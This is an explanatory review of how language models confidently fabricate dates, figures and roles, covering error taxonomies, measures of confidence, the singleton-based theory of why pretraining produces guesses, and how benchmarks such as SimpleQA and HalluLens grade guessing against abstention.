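# Confident fabrication of dates, figures and roles by language models: measurement, patterns and remedies

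## What counts as a fabricated date, figure or role

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. When asked a factual question, they often give a precise but false date, number or job title in the same tone as a correct answer. Researchers treat this as one form of hallucination, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines as fluent text that is factually wrong or unsupported by outside evidence.

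The sentence "Edwin Harrowgate, born on 9 March 1874, gave £12,000 to Wexcombe Infirmary and later served as its treasurer" describes a man who never existed, and contains a date, a figure and a role. If Harrowgate were real, the date could be completely wrong, have the right day but the wrong year, or be the date of his baptism. The sum could be off by a factor of ten, or be the total raised by the whole appeal. The role leaves more room for error, because it can be wrong even when every name is right. Harrowgate might have chaired the board, his brother might have been the treasurer, or the infirmary might have given money to him. The error analysis in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) has separate categories for such cases: a wrong relation between the right entities, a wrong entity, and a reversed relation.

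A fabricated detail is a specific date, figure or role that a model states as fact and that is false or has no basis in its training data or in the supplied text. A role assignment links a person or organisation to what they did or were, so author, chief executive, victim and accused are all roles.

### How a model fills the gap

A model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. After "Edwin Harrowgate, born on 9 March", nearly all of the probability goes to tokens that can begin a year, because that is what follows such phrases in the training text. This happens whether or not any document mentioned Harrowgate. If the model stored his birth year, the probability is concentrated on that year. Otherwise it is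 spread over many plausible years, but the software still picks one, so the reader sees a year either way.

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these cases apart in three older models, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. They counted an answer as guesswork if it was of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, but changed when they reworded the prompt. Other answers stayed the same but rested on a surface cue. For instance, "London" can follow "was born in" because the two often occur together. To isolate answers based on such cues, the researchers used a name generator, so that the models could not be recalling stored facts. The models still gave stable answers, such as "South Korea" for a Korean-looking name.

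A correct answer is also weak evidence that the model has stored the fact. Saynova and colleagues re-examined 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL that earlier work had treated as recall. They judged that 510 probably relied on surface cues, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. Their examples are mostly places and nationalities. Dates should offer fewer cues. A name may suggest a country or a generation, but the name Edwin Harrowgate gives no clue to a date like 9 March, which is why theoretical work on guessing uses birthdays as its standard example.

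### Tasks and stages of training

A closed-book question is one the model must answer from memory, without search or documents. In a grounded task, the model must take its answer from a text in the prompt, as when it summarises a report.

Whether a date, figure or role is correct depends on the task. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* describes a test in which the model Llama 4 Scout was given data that placed the Battle of White Mountain in 2013 and was told to preserve all values exactly. The model wrote 1620, the year the battle took place. That would be correct as a closed-book answer, but it is an error in the grounded task because it misinforms a user who wants to know what the document says.

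Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Knowledge editing changes a finished model so that it gives a new answer about one fact, ideally without affecting its other answers.

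Abstention means declining to give a specific answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Benchmarks differ in whether they reward it. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct.

### Four errors that look alike

When a model gets something wrong about Harrowgate, at least four different things may have happened. A grader who only compares the answer with a key will mark them all the same.

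The model may have invented the detail because its training data contained neither the correct fact nor the incorrect one. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, call this a Type C error. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a model names the first person to travel to Mars as "Sarah Collins in 2022", inventing the person, the date and the achievement.

An outdated answer states something that was once true. If Harrowgate had been treasurer when the developers collected their data and had resigned a month later, the model would still identify him as treasurer. Researchers disagree about whether this is hallucination. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, say it is not, because the answer agrees with what the model learned; they reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the prompt. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of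 hallucinations in Large Language Models*, lists outdated training data among the causes of hallucination. The distinction matters little to the person reading the answer, but newer data would correct this error and not some others.

A detail can also belong to somebody else. The year 1874, for example, might be the birth year of another Harrowgate or of a better-known hospital treasurer. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy for detecting hallucinations, separates confusion between individuals, periods or events from failures of recall and from invented entities. These classes are hard to tell apart from outside the model. Ravichander and colleagues examined 500 cases in which models gave US senators the wrong college. For the Llama models, the correct college was commonly present in C4, a public web corpus used as a stand-in for their training data, so missing data cannot explain most of those errors.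 This does not show where the wrong colleges came from, and facts about other people are only one possible source.

Finally, a model may miscopy or miscalculate a number from a text in its prompt, turning £1,200 into £12,000 or adding up instalments wrongly. When Ravichander and colleagues checked 100 false statements in news summaries by the stronger models in their test, 83 misstated something in the article and 17 added information from outside it. People also get numbers wrong. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) counted 79 number errors among the mistakes corrected in 234 notices from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei.

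One output can mix these types. In April 2026 Sam Illingworth, a researcher, asked Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops and environmental change. As he recounts in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), the summary reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%, and dated the paper to 2019. The study was qualitative, did not look at memory and appeared in 2018. The 27% looks like pure invention. The year could be a guess, the date of some neighbouring paper or, if the prompt included the text, a slip in copying. (Illingworth adds that in his own use things have since become much better.)

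### Three meanings of "confident"

People nearly always describe these errors as confident, a word that has three meanings in research. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts earlier work by the same three meanings: confidence that a model puts into words, confidence read from token probabilities, and confidence inferred from consistency across repeated answers.

In everyday use, a confident answer is one without a hedge such as "I think" or "might". In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with the key name removed ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. Only 2.1% used words like "definitely"; the rest were mostly plain statements, though the coding scheme also counted "likely" as unhedged. Hedged answers were wrong more often than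 unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), so a hedge gave some warning of error.

Confidence can also mean that the model gave the tokens of its answer a high probability. A common score is the geometric mean, which is the *m*-th root of the product of the probabilities of the answer's *m* tokens. Suppose a model writes 1874 as "18", "7" and "4", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability of that exact year is their product, 0.018. The geometric mean is 0.26, because the near-certain century pulls it up. The score also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only that text. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

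The remaining meaning of "confident" is that the model gives the same answer each time. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives the usual formula, which is to ask *n* times, count how often the most frequent answer appears, and divide by *n*. If seven of ten replies give 1874, the confidence is 0.7.

Token probability, agreement between repeated answers, and wording can give different pictures of a model's confidence. "9 March 1874" and "March 9, 1874" split the token probability between them, but a count that treats them as the same date finds full agreement. The wording may reflect neither measure. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested the 2019 model GPT-2 XL using a standard measure of how improbable a text is to a model. Invented history scored about two and a half times as high as real history, but the model's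 output expressed no more doubt about unfamiliar material than about familiar material.

When asked to rate its confidence, a model does not simply report its token probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two for 30 models on eight classification tasks and found an average item-level correlation of only 0.135. The tasks had fixed answer options and were not about dates, so the figure may not carry over.

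A model's stated confidence can be useful even when it agrees only weakly with token probabilities. On 99 trivia questions, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that a confidence score given alongside the answer ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 95% of the time, for both DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement with three further replies did so less than 80% of the time. All three further replies repeated four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight, including one that credited something to the wrong boxer. The percentages are rough because the models made so few errors.

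A model can be confident in any of the three senses and still be wrong, even when it has the right answer stored. *HACK* (2025) looked only at wrong answers given when the model had the right one stored, and found that 9% to 43% of them came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. In some of the examples in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), the answer is wrong even though it has a high token probability and repeated answers agree in meaning.

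### Why these details deserve separate study

Dates, figures and roles are easier to check than most of what a model writes. A reader can compare a year with the record, but two careful readers can disagree over whether a summary of someone's philosophy is fair. Records can also be wrong. Meyer and colleagues found an answer key that gave the tennis player Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam titles, when the model's answer of eight was correct. Models commonly make mistakes about dates, figures and roles. On *C-FAITH* (2025), a Chinese-language benchmark, models were most prone to mistakes about entities and about time and place.

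A single token can change the whole claim. A poorly chosen adjective usually leaves a sentence's main claim intact, but writing "accused" instead of "victim" makes a different allegation, and one wrong digit can move Harrowgate's birth by decades. The sentence is still fluent, so its style doesn't reveal the error.

Precision itself may make a claim more persuasive. Illingworth writes that a figure like 27% "makes a sentence feel checked", and experiments with people give him some support. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes work by Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues in which volunteers judged strangers more confident if they gave a distance as 20.85 miles rather than 21, and preferred price advice of $63 to advice of $60. Inferring confidence from precision is reasonable when the speaker is a person. *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang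 and Schwarz, 2013) cites earlier findings that speakers tend to choose finer-grained expressions when they are sure of what they say. A language model can produce an exact year as easily as a vague one, so precision is a much less useful cue in its output.

It is less certain that readers extend this trust to software. Zhang and Schwarz asked participants to estimate what a shop had paid for a DVD drive. When the retailer quoted the selling price, people guessed a cost $8.20 below a round $30 but only $4.70 below a precise $29.75. When a computer program supplied the price, the difference disappeared. In the medical study *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, extra decimal places made an estimate less believable. A chatbot is software that writes like a person, so readers could plausibly respond to it as they would to either a person or a program. These experiments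 all used quantities, so they don't show how readers respond to an exact birthday or a job title.

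## Theory: why models guess at facts that follow no pattern

The best-known theory of these errors comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation, which dates from 2001. Each invented a different title, and they gave the years as 2002, 2005 and 2007.

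The authors, three of them at OpenAI, argue that pretraining produces such answers even if the training text contains no errors at all. They prove it by comparing two jobs, writing true statements and recognising them. (The rest of the paper asks why later training leaves the guessing in place, and blames benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.)

### From recognising true statements to writing them

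The argument starts with a finite set of plausible statements, some valid (V) and the rest errors (E). If each statement gives a person's birthday as a day and month, each person contributes one valid statement and 364 errors, ignoring leap years. A coin toss then decides each item in a quiz. On heads, the item is a valid statement, drawn with the same frequency as in the training text. On tails, it is a random error from E. The candidate has to label each item as valid or an error.

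Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Kalai and colleagues count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as rejected otherwise. Each mistake in the quiz then has a harmful effect when the model writes.

The model accepts a statement only if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement comes up in the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model writes any false statement it accepts more than twice as often as the quiz contains it.

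The model may also reject true statements. If it had never read about Edwin Harrowgate, it would probably reject "Edwin Harrowgate was born on 9 March". Suppose the true statements it rejects make up 20% of the training text, and so 10% of the quiz. A calibrated model gives the statements it rejects about the same total probability as they have in the training text, which is 20%. The true ones can account for little of that, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements, which is again about twice the quiz error.

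Together these give the bound:

generation error ≥ 2 × quiz error − |V|/|E| − δ

Generation error is the probability that a statement the model writes is false, and quiz error is the share of quiz items it mislabels. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is 1/364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text that those statements make up. Kalai and colleagues expect this gap to be small after pretraining. If it were large, training would not have reached a minimum, because scaling all those probabilities up or down together would still lower the training loss.

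If a model cannot distinguish true statements from false ones at all, its quiz error is one half and the lower bound on its generation error is close to 100%. The argument applies to any system that fits the distribution of its training text well, whether or not it writes one token at a time.

### Unseen birthdays and Good–Turing estimation

Models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues represent an arbitrary fact as a question with one right answer, picked at random from a set of candidates and independently of every other answer. A model can memorise the birthdays it has read. The others played no part in training, so the proof can treat them as if they were picked at random after training ended. On average, no model can then label them more accurately than a coin toss. The quiz error is therefore at least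 about half the share of questions that concern unseen people, so twice the quiz error is at least about that share.

That share has to be estimated, since nobody can count the facts that a corpus leaves out. Alan Turing devised a way to do this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 12 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is 12/100, or 12%. A sample with many one-off sightings probably comes from a place with many species still to find.

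Singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in the training data, play the part of the one-off sightings. With a probability of at least 99%, Kalai and colleagues show,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E*min − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the number of singletons divided by *N*. *E*min is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 above it is the number of valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The term with √*N* allows for chance in the sample, and δ is miscalibration as before.

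The bound concerns errors on facts that appear nowhere in the training data. Singletons only help to estimate how common those facts are, so the bound would hold even if a model memorised every singleton.

### A worked example

For example, the training text might cover a group of 1,000 people by giving the birthdays of 200 exactly once, those of 300 more than once, for a total of 800 mentions, and those of the other 500 never. *N* counts mentions, not people, so it is 200 + 800 = 1,000, and *s* is 200/1,000, or 20%. By the Good–Turing estimate, about one in five further birthday questions will concern the 500 people whose birthdays never appeared. A calibrated model that always answers has to guess at those, and a random guess is right once in 365 times, so the model should get just under 20% of all questions wrong.

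That is the informal prediction. At this size the theorem itself guarantees nothing. The term 2/364 takes off only half a percentage point, but the sampling term is (35 + 41.4)/31.6, or about 2.42, which is twelve times the singleton rate. Good–Turing estimation alone is much tighter: with 1,000 mentions, the estimate is within 19 percentage points of the truth with 99% confidence. The floor only becomes useful in much larger samples. If the singleton rate stays at 20% and δ is zero, it develops like this:

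| Mentions of birthdays (*N*) | Sampling term | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | none |
| 100,000 | 0.33 | none |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |

Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper bound. Some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about the singleton rate, *s*, plus a smaller sampling term. In a large sample, *s* is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

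The error rate depends on which people users ask about. If the 300 better-known people had 9,800 mentions between them, *N* would be 10,000 and the same 200 singletons would make up only 2%. The predicted error rate would also fall to 2%, but only because the theorem assumes that questions follow the same distribution as the training text, so most would be about the better-known people. If users asked about all 1,000 people equally often, half of the questions would be about people whose birthdays the model had never read, and it would get nearly all of those wrong. Kalai and colleagues accept that their assumption is unrealistic and expect higher error rates where it fails.

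### The earlier result on calibration

Kalai and Vempala (2023) linked singletons to hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They considered models that write without a prompt, after training on documents that each contain at most one fact, which is always true. Their standard example is a sentence about who ate what, where and when, such as a woman having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well must give such sentences some probability, but almost any that it makes up will be false.

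They define calibration over facts instead of tokens. If a model produces certain claims with probability *z*, then on average those claims should also make up a share *z* of real text. For a corpus of *n* documents they show that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

The factor of 300 weakens the formula for birthdays without a year. Each has 364 wrong answers and one right one, so the term is 300/364, or about 0.82, and the formula gives no useful lower bound unless more than 82% of the birthdays are singletons. If the date includes a year from anywhere in a century, there are over 36,000 wrong answers and the term drops below one percentage point. The 2025 paper replaces the term with 2/364 and adds questions and "I don't know" responses to the theoretical model.

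One objection is that very few facts can appear only once in a corpus the size of the web. Kalai and Vempala reply that developers make an effort to remove duplicates, and that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. For example, minutes of public meetings are full of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats, and an obituary may be the only place that gives a person's birthday.

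### Which dates, figures and roles are arbitrary

The assumption that facts follow no pattern holds almost perfectly for birthdays and most vote counts. A model might infer from the size of the electorate that a candidate received around 14,000 votes, but no pattern would let it infer that the exact figure was 14,382.

Years are less arbitrary, because the context usually narrows them. If Harrowgate was a hospital treasurer in 1910, he was probably born between 1830 and 1885. If further clues left five candidates, four would be wrong, so the term 2/*E*min would be 2/4 and would lower the floor by 50 percentage points. The model could still guess wrong, but the singleton bound would be of little use for estimating how often.

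For roles, the bound is often uninformative. If the only candidates are victim, accused and witness, there are two wrong answers and the correction is 2/2, or 100 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues give a separate bound for questions with *C* options, exactly one of them right, and no way to abstain. The error rate is then at least 2(1 − 1/*C*) times the quiz error of the best classifier of this kind. With three roles and no information, the quiz error is one half and the minimum error rate is two thirds, the same as for blind guessing.

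Some roles also follow from other facts. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. A model that has learned the rule can work this out without having read it. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to get such systematic facts wrong, and regard the errors that do occur as closer to failures of reasoning. They also see no statistical reason for errors in grounded tasks, because a system could check its draft against the supplied text.

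The theory has more difficulty explaining invented references to articles and books. Titles, authors and years look arbitrary, but a published paper usually appears in several indexes and on its authors' web pages, so few references should appear only once in the training data. On this theory, pretraining does not force models to invent references, but models have done so. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one reason.

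The theory also treats all wrong answers alike. A date that is off by a day counts the same as one that is off by six months, and a vote total that is off by one counts the same as one that is off by a factor of ten. Kalai and colleagues list this among the limitations of their framework.

### Models that abstain

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound still holds because the calibration term, δ, grows. In the worked example, suppose a model has memorised all the birthdays it has read and abstains on the rest. It gives "I don't know" a probability of 1 for the 500 missing people, whereas the training text always states a date. The statements it accepts therefore make up 100% of its own output but only about 80% of the training distribution, so δ is about 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate.

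Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that anyone could build a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and abstains on everything else. The floor applies to base models, which are models straight after pretraining. These abstain only about as often as the writers of their training text did, which is seldom, because people don't usually mention a stranger's birthday just to say they don't know it.

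Later training can move a model away from this. Kalai and Vempala cite GPT-4, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining. After reinforcement learning, it was less well calibrated but hallucinated less often. Developers choose how far to take this, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, acknowledges that most evaluations encourage guessing.

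Giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replace calibration with a simpler property they call innovation, the probability that a model produces statements absent from its training data. Under the main assumptions of the 2023 paper, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and a model that hallucinates must be innovating. One version of the 2023 bound became vacuous once the corpus grew large enough, which left open the possibility that more data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava show that it won't, as long as the model keeps producing unseen statements.

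Their result rests on the strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for the birthday of someone the model has never read about, but wrong for a statement that can be inferred from others, such as that Carol is Alice's grandmother. A model that produced only statements it had already seen would be of little use for tasks that require inference.

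### Experiments and the problem of limited memory

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper, Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical". Miao and Kearns tested the earlier bound in training experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They found that hallucination rose with the share of singletons and fell when they deliberately made a model less calibrated. The effects varied so much in size between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns advise against using the bound as a formula for error rates. It seems best not to treat the 20% in the worked example as a precise prediction either.

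The singleton argument also doesn't cover errors about facts that were in the training data. Several papers from 2026 trace these errors to limited memory. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) separates them from guesses about missing facts, using a theoretical model in which every answer is random and the learner can store only a fixed number of bits. A day-and-month birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so 1,000 of them need roughly one kilobyte. A modern model is much larger than that, but Guo and Li argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) that the memory effectively available for one family of random facts can be far smaller than the parameter count suggests.

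Xu and colleagues calculate the errors that limited storage would cause even if a model had seen every fact in training. If the model stores *b* bits per fact and still accepts every true statement, it must also accept at least a share 2^−*b* of the false ones. (This holds exactly only when true statements are a vanishing fraction of the candidates.) With four bits per birthday, it would have to accept about 23 of the 364 wrong dates for each person. A stricter threshold would reject some of these wrong dates, but also some true ones.

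Learning rules uses up the same memory as storing facts. Xu and colleagues trained small models on invented family-style relations and included every basic fact in the training data. When they raised the number of rules from 16 to 6,400, models of a given size accepted more false facts. Larger models did better. The experiments did not measure how much memory went to rules and how much to facts.

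The two explanations differ over how confident a wrong answer should be. In the theory of Kalai and colleagues, an ideal calibrated model that has never read about a person spreads its probability evenly over all 365 possible birthdays, so asking again should usually produce a different date, as it did with DeepSeek-V3. Guo and Li find that a model with limited memory does best by giving every true fact high confidence and every false claim either no confidence or exactly as much as a true fact. A wrong date given that much confidence would look just like a memorised fact.

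## Benchmarks: how recall is separated from guessing, and how models score

The singleton bound describes an ideal model that always answers. Real models abstain on some questions, some much more often than others. Benchmarks measure this by putting the same closed-book questions to many models and comparing the responses with an answer key. Checking only for a match would grade an invented year the same as "I don't know", so the main benchmarks use at least three grades.

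### SimpleQA and its three grades

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024, and it soon became the usual test of short factual answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 questions, each with a single answer. Dates make up 32.8% of the answers, names of people 24.1% and numbers 15.3%. Many of the questions about people state a role, and the model has to supply the name, as in "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?"

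Human trainers wrote the questions. Each answer had to stay the same over time, and each question had to specify how precise the answer should be, so trainers asked "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the researchers dropped any question on which the two disagreed. Trainers also looked at four responses to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong.

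To find out how many faults remained, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers as incorrect, but 15 were actually correct and 13 were the trainer's mistakes, such as giving only the year when the question asked for month and year. The other 28 exposed real faults, which is why the estimated error rate is about 3%. Some of these faults involved dates. Two reputable websites disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

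A prompted version of ChatGPT grades the answers in SimpleQA. If the key gives Edwin Harrowgate's birth year as 1874, then "1874" and "probably 1874, but I would check" are both correct. "1871" and "I think 1871" are both incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. SimpleQA's error rates therefore include some hedged answers, which are not confident in the everyday sense. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses themselves and disagreed with two of the grades.

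The first results showed how much it matters to count unattempted questions separately. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and left 1.0% unattempted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer right (28.9%) but also far fewer wrong (36.1%), because it left 35.0% unattempted.

### Repairing the grading of dates and figures

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts the benchmark to 1,000 questions and corrects many of its faults. The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model's knowledge of one obscure subject could change its score. The Google researchers removed such near-duplicates, rebalanced the answer types, and corrected date questions whose answer key was more or less precise than the question required.

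Their largest change to grading concerned numbers. The original grader had instructions to accept a figure only if it matched the key to the last significant digit. The new key states an accepted range for each question, according to the size and kind of the quantity:

| Quantity | Accepted error | Share of the 201 numeric questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and values that are exact by nature | none | 44% |
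| Medium quantities, generally 51 to 10,000 | about 1% | 42% |
| Quantities above 10,000 | about 5% | 6% |

The remaining 8% were identifiers, codes or errors in the data. One question is how many UN Volunteers served around the world in 2019. The answer is 8,282, and the new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, so 8,333, which was wrong under the old rule, is now correct.

Accepting a range of answers avoids penalizing models for rounding, but it also counts some invented figures as correct. One question is about the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, which was 2,111,578. One model gave 2,111,532 as the exact number according to official figures. That figure is fabricated, but it now counts as correct because any number between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157 does. The accepted ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the 1,073 questions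 then in the set, a gain of roughly 20 answers, or one in ten of the numeric questions. SimpleQA Verified scores therefore slightly understate how often models fabricate figures.

The new instructions also cover answers that list several candidates. "Either 1871 or 1874, more likely 1874" commits to one year, and the grader judges that year. "Either 1871 or 1874, I'm not sure which" counts as not attempted, so a model can't earn a point by listing every plausible year. The grader treats vague figures more leniently than other hedged answers. If the answer key is 120,000 citations with a small margin, "100k" is incorrect but "around 100k" is not attempted. A wrong name is still incorrect when the model adds "I think".

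Some errors remained after the cleaning. One sample question in the paper asks for the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, but the listed answer, 33.7738, is the city's longitude. The latitude is about 14 degrees south, so a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the new benchmark, answering 55.3% of the questions correctly and 43.6% incorrectly. Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% correctly and 16.3% incorrectly, and did not attempt the other 64.5%. These scores are for models working from memory. Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools performed nearly perfectly.

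### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4 did better depends on how the scoring weighs a wrong answer against a missing one. For example, a benchmark might ask for the birth years of 1,000 people when a model knows only 200 of them. The model can abstain on the other 800 or guess. A guess is more likely to be right when the context leaves fewer plausible years, so the table covers guesses among 20 equally likely years and among five.

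| | Abstains on 800 | Guesses among 20 years | Guesses among 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | 240 | 360 |
| Wrong | 0 | 760 | 640 |
| Accuracy | 20% | 24% | 36% |
| Accuracy given attempted | 100% | 24% | 36% |
| F-score | 33% | 24% | 36% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 20 | −52 | −28 |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. Wrong answers carry no penalty, so guessing can only help. A model that guessed the day and month on 800 questions, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right each time, would get about two right and 798 wrong, and would rank above a model that abstained.

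Accuracy given attempted leaves out questions on which the model abstained. It has the opposite weakness, because a model could score 100% by answering only one question it was sure of.

SimpleQA's headline number, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of these two measures. It simplifies to

F = 2 × right ÷ (questions + attempts)

Each extra guess adds 1 to the denominator of this fraction and, if it has a probability *q* of being right, an average of 2*q* to the numerator. The F-score therefore rises whenever *q* is greater than half the current F-score. The abstaining model in the table has an F-score of 33%, so guessing raises its score if each guess has more than about a 17% chance of being right. Picking one year from 20 gives only a 5% chance, but picking one from five gives 20%, so the model can improve its F-score by guessing even though this adds 640 false birth years.

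Wei and colleagues acknowledge this loophole, which Adam Kalai pointed out to them. Its effect is visible in their results, where GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had almost the same F-score (8.6 and 8.2), even though GPT-4o mini answered 90.5% of the questions incorrectly and Claude 3 Haiku 19.6%.

Their alternative is to give one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention and −*p* for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability *q* of being right then earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*p* on average by answering. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence *t*, the penalty has to be

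*p* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. With a penalty of 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are right, which no model managed on SimpleQA in 2024. The choice of threshold depends on how the answers will be used. A pub quiz team loses little by guessing Harrowgate's birth year, but a biographer who prints the wrong year has to issue a correction.

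Kalai and colleagues use the SimpleQA results of two small OpenAI models to illustrate the problem. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are derived from them.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No specific answer | 1% | 52% |
| Accuracy given attempted | 24% | 46% |
| F-score | 24% | 30% |
| Score per 100 questions, penalty 1 | −51 | −4 |
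| Score per 100 questions, penalty 9 | −651 | −212 |

The older o4-mini is two points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers and does worse on every other measure. With a penalty for wrong answers, both models score below zero, so a model that abstained on every question would beat them. Haas and colleagues found a similar pattern on the cleaned questions, where o4-mini was right more often than GPT-5 mini (23.0% against 17.3%) and attempted more than twice as many questions.

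o4-mini's lead could come from lucky guesses, differences in what the two models know, or both, and these explanations can't be distinguished from the scores alone. Three-way grading separates guesses from recall only when the guess is wrong or the model declines to make one, because a correct year earns the same grade whether the model recalled it or picked it from five candidates.

### Three ratios called a hallucination rate

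Even when two benchmarks grade answers in the same way, their hallucination rates may not be comparable. The results for gpt-5-thinking-mini give three different values:

- Kalai and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions, which gives 26%.
- AA-Omniscience, a newer benchmark, divides them by all responses that were not correct, which gives 26/78, or 33%.
- HalluLens divides them by the questions that the model tried to answer, which gives 26/48, or 54%.

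For o4-mini, the same three calculations give 75%, 99% and 76%. It looks about three times as bad as the newer model on the first two ratios, but only 1.4 times as bad on the third. The third ratio indicates how far to trust an answer the model has given. The second shows what the model does when it lacks the right answer, so it comes closest to measuring guessing.

For HalluLens, Bang and colleagues wanted to test models on facts in their training data, so they took their questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. In the short-answer test, a language model writes 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages for each run, which makes it hard for developers to train on the test. The pages range from obscure to prominent. A check on a subset found that 2.8% of the generated answers were wrong.

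HalluLens counts an abstention as a "false refusal" because the answer was presumably in the model's training data. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, refused 57% of the questions and got 27% of the rest wrong. GPT-4o refused only 4% but got 45% of the rest wrong. Of all the questions, GPT-4o answered 53% correctly and Llama 32%.

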